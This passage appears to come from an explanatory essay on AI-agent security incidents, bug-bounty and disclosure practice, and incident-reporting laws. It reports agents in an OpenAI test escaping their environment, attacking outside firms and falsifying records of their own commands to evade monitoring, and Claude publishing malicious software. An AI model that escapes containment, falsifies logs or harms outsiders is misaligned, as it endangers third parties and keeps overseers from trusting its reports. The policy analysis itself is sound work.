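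Using AI agents makes these rules harder to follow. An agent told to look for sensitive material may read hundreds of messages in an open mailbox before anyone checks on it, whereas a person can stop after one. A researcher who uses agents would need to keep full logs and limit in advance what the agents can read, much as a company does with a sandbox.

#### How serious was it?

Cathedral said its findings should warn American companies that ordinary business software could expose even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the report. He concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he called such risks a widespread and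 difficult problem.

Stamos's view seems about right on the published facts. Salary records and internal discussions are sensitive, and a spy could use them to plan a further attack. But the intrusion is not evidence that an outsider could steal Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that Cathedral first failed against its own software, which is slight evidence against that possibility.

Cathedral had a commercial reason to make the finding sound important, and Anthropic had a similar reason to make it sound minor. Cathedral had raised $160 million, and three federal agencies had recently hired it for security work.

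In a case that went more smoothly the previous month, three researchers at the Indian firm Hacktron used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that they combined two flaws to reach employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent under $3,000 on AI, demonstrated their access by proposing a code change through Codex, and received $6,500.

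That is a small reward for reaching employees' accounts at a leading AI company, and well below OpenAI's advertised maximum. A criminal or a foreign government might have paid much more.

### More reports than people can handle

The surge in AI-assisted reports has affected bounty programmes beyond Chrome's. SecurityWeek reported that Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, even if individual rewards fell. Anthropic's policy allows the company to close theoretical reports written by AI and requires finders to validate each flaw and submit a working demonstration.

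By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had also disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, about 12%. Some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and others had only recently received their reports.

People reviewed these reports before Anthropic sent them, so poor quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Maintainers still have to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a safe fix. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic answers part of that criticism by publishing details on the dashboard once a flaw's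 disclosure window has closed.

Large companies have adapted faster. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual. Volunteers who maintain a library in their spare time can't expand their work like that, and agent sandboxes may depend on such libraries.

This makes it harder to choose a fair disclosure deadline. A longer deadline gives maintainers time to work through the reports, but someone else with a capable model may find the same flaw in the meantime. A single deadline for every project is likely to be too short for some maintainers and too long for the users of other projects. Anthropic's bounty does not cover a widely publicised flaw in other people's software until a patch has been available for 30 days. This gives Anthropic time to apply the patch, but 30 days is a long time now that attackers can study patches with AI.

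The US standards agency NIST adds severity scores and other analysis to records in the public CVE catalogue. According to *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a blog post by the critical commentator flyingpenguin, NIST announced in April 2026 that it would do this only for flaws that attackers are known to use, or that affect software used by the federal government or certain critical software. For other flaws, the only score may come from the vendor or whoever issued the CVE. The 1.8 rating for Claude Code's empty-list flaw is a good reason not to rely on a single score.

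### Three laws and their thresholds

Bounties leave companies free to decide what to tell the public. Three recent laws require some reports, but their thresholds and deadlines differ considerably.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

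A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without the owner's permission. A demonstration by a good-faith researcher does not count, however serious the flaw. The Act separately requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a software update. The first two deadlines for these reports are the same as for actively exploited flaws, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

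The **EU AI Act** has two sets of rules on serious incidents. One applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring or critical infrastructure but not ordinary coding agents. Providers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The other set applies to companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed sets more specific deadlines. Signatories agree to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if it contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical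 infrastructure.

California's **SB 53** took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Most of the incidents that SB 53 defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but the one most relevant to sandboxes does not. This definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

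| | Exploited flaw in a shipped agent sandbox | Escape inside a company's own test environment | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report within 24 hours if a malicious actor used the flaw | Usually no report from the company running the test | Authorities and affected users |
| EU AI Act | Report only if a model was involved in a serious incident | Possible report if agents attack outsiders | Authorities |
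| SB 53 | Report only after severe harm or qualifying deception | Possible report if the model deceived its developer | State officials; later an anonymised summary |

### An attack on a shipped sandbox

If criminals used a flaw in Cursor or Claude Code to escape the sandbox and steal developers' keys, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably apply, because both are software products sold in the EU. The vendor would have to warn the authorities within a day of learning about the attack. It would also have to inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves.

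The attack would very likely become public, because a warning to thousands of developers rarely stays private. This would address much of Guan's complaint about Claude Code, whose users never received an advisory for the empty-list flaw. But the Act would have helped them only if someone had found evidence of an attack. The public record of Claude Code's later file-writing flaw listed no known exploitation, so a similar flaw today would not trigger the duty to report.

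This threshold also gives vendors a perverse incentive to keep few logs, since with fewer logs they are less likely to find reliable evidence of exploitation and have to report it. Users of a local agent may have no logs at all.

The same isolation software can fall under different rules depending on whether a customer installs it or rents it as a hosted sandbox. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover a service that customers only rent over the internet, unless it is part of a product. Another EU law, NIS2, requires cloud providers to report significant incidents, also with a first warning within 24 hours.

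### An escape inside a test environment

OpenAI's July incident happened before the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules took effect. Even under those rules, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the escape itself, because its research environment was not a product it sold.

JFrog might have had to report, because the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, which JFrog sells. That depends partly on whether an AI agent acting against its operator's wishes is a "malicious actor". The definition was evidently written with human attackers in mind, and lawyers could argue either way. It would be odd to require a report when a person exploits a flaw but not when hundreds of agents do.

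The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models fit the break-in at Hugging Face better, because OpenAI's models took part in a cyberattack on an outside company. But those rules are aimed at models placed on the EU market, and the model behind about 95% of the agents was an internal prototype. If only that model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that the incident was outside the Act.

A duty to report under SB 53 would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way the law covers. METR found that agents had falsified records of their own commands, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The law excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI could still reasonably dispute that small tests of falsification showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

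Even if both laws applied, the public might not have learned anything. The AI Office generally keeps such reports confidential, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. From 2027, the state is due to publish an annual summary without companies' names. The summary could show that incidents are becoming more common, but it would not help a reader check a particular company's claim of isolation.

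OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, sooner than these deadlines required. The earlier takeover of its package service would have been much less likely to meet any of the thresholds, because OpenAI did not know of any harm to outsiders. The laws are therefore weakest at requiring this kind of early warning, which would have been the most useful.

Other laws may still require disclosure after an escape, particularly if an agent obtains personal data. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, examines a case in which Claude published malicious software that 15 outside systems downloaded. The firm points out that the model never reached those systems and had no information about them. A company that checks only for systems its agent contacted could therefore miss victims who may need to be notified.

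### Proposals for an investigator or a reporting body

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a coordination centre that would receive reports about AI flaws and send them to everyone affected. Many AI flaws affect several companies' products, such as the one Pillar found in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and a finder may not know whom to tell. The researchers also proposed standard report forms and legal protection for good-faith researchers.

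An incident investigator would instead establish what happened in a small number of serious cases, as METR proposed in July and as official investigators do after plane crashes. With legal powers, it could obtain records from every company involved. After the Irregular incidents, for example, it could have compared Anthropic's prompts and messages with Irregular's network settings and found out why nobody checked the connection.

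Public reports could help attackers, because a detailed account of an escape can serve as instructions, and AI now makes such instructions easier to use. To limit this risk, an investigator could publish only the date, the type of failure, who was affected and whether a fix exists, and share the technical details only with people who need to make repairs. Project Zero's early announcements show that outsiders can learn of a problem without learning how to exploit it.

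Another objection is that a reporting body would add to the reports already overwhelming maintainers, and the experience of 2026 supports this. A coordination centre that merely forwarded every submission would make maintainers' work harder. To be useful, it would have to reject reports without a working demonstration, combine duplicates and perhaps help write fixes. That would take skilled staff, and it is unclear who would pay them.

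The objection is much weaker when applied to a national investigator. Only a few of the 44 incidents that METR documented in May would have justified a full investigation. The investigator could choose those cases itself and leave ordinary software flaws to the existing system.

Companies might also become less open if they expected each admission to lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. OpenAI volunteered that its staff had let a run continue after a security alert, but it might not have disclosed this if a regulator could have fined it for the decision. METR had a similar worry about publishing a harsh report.

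Aviation offers a partial model for encouraging AI companies to report security problems. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not punish anyone, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Pilots who report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA get some protection from penalties. AI companies could get similar protection for prompt and complete reports, and lose it if they concealed something.

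This arrangement could make it harder for victims to prove a claim, and companies could try to use the protection to avoid responsibility for careless decisions. But relying on companies' goodwill also has drawbacks. Google disclosed its incident involving Irregular more than a month after Anthropic disclosed its own, and Irregular never published a total. An investigator with the power to demand records would have needed their cooperation much less.
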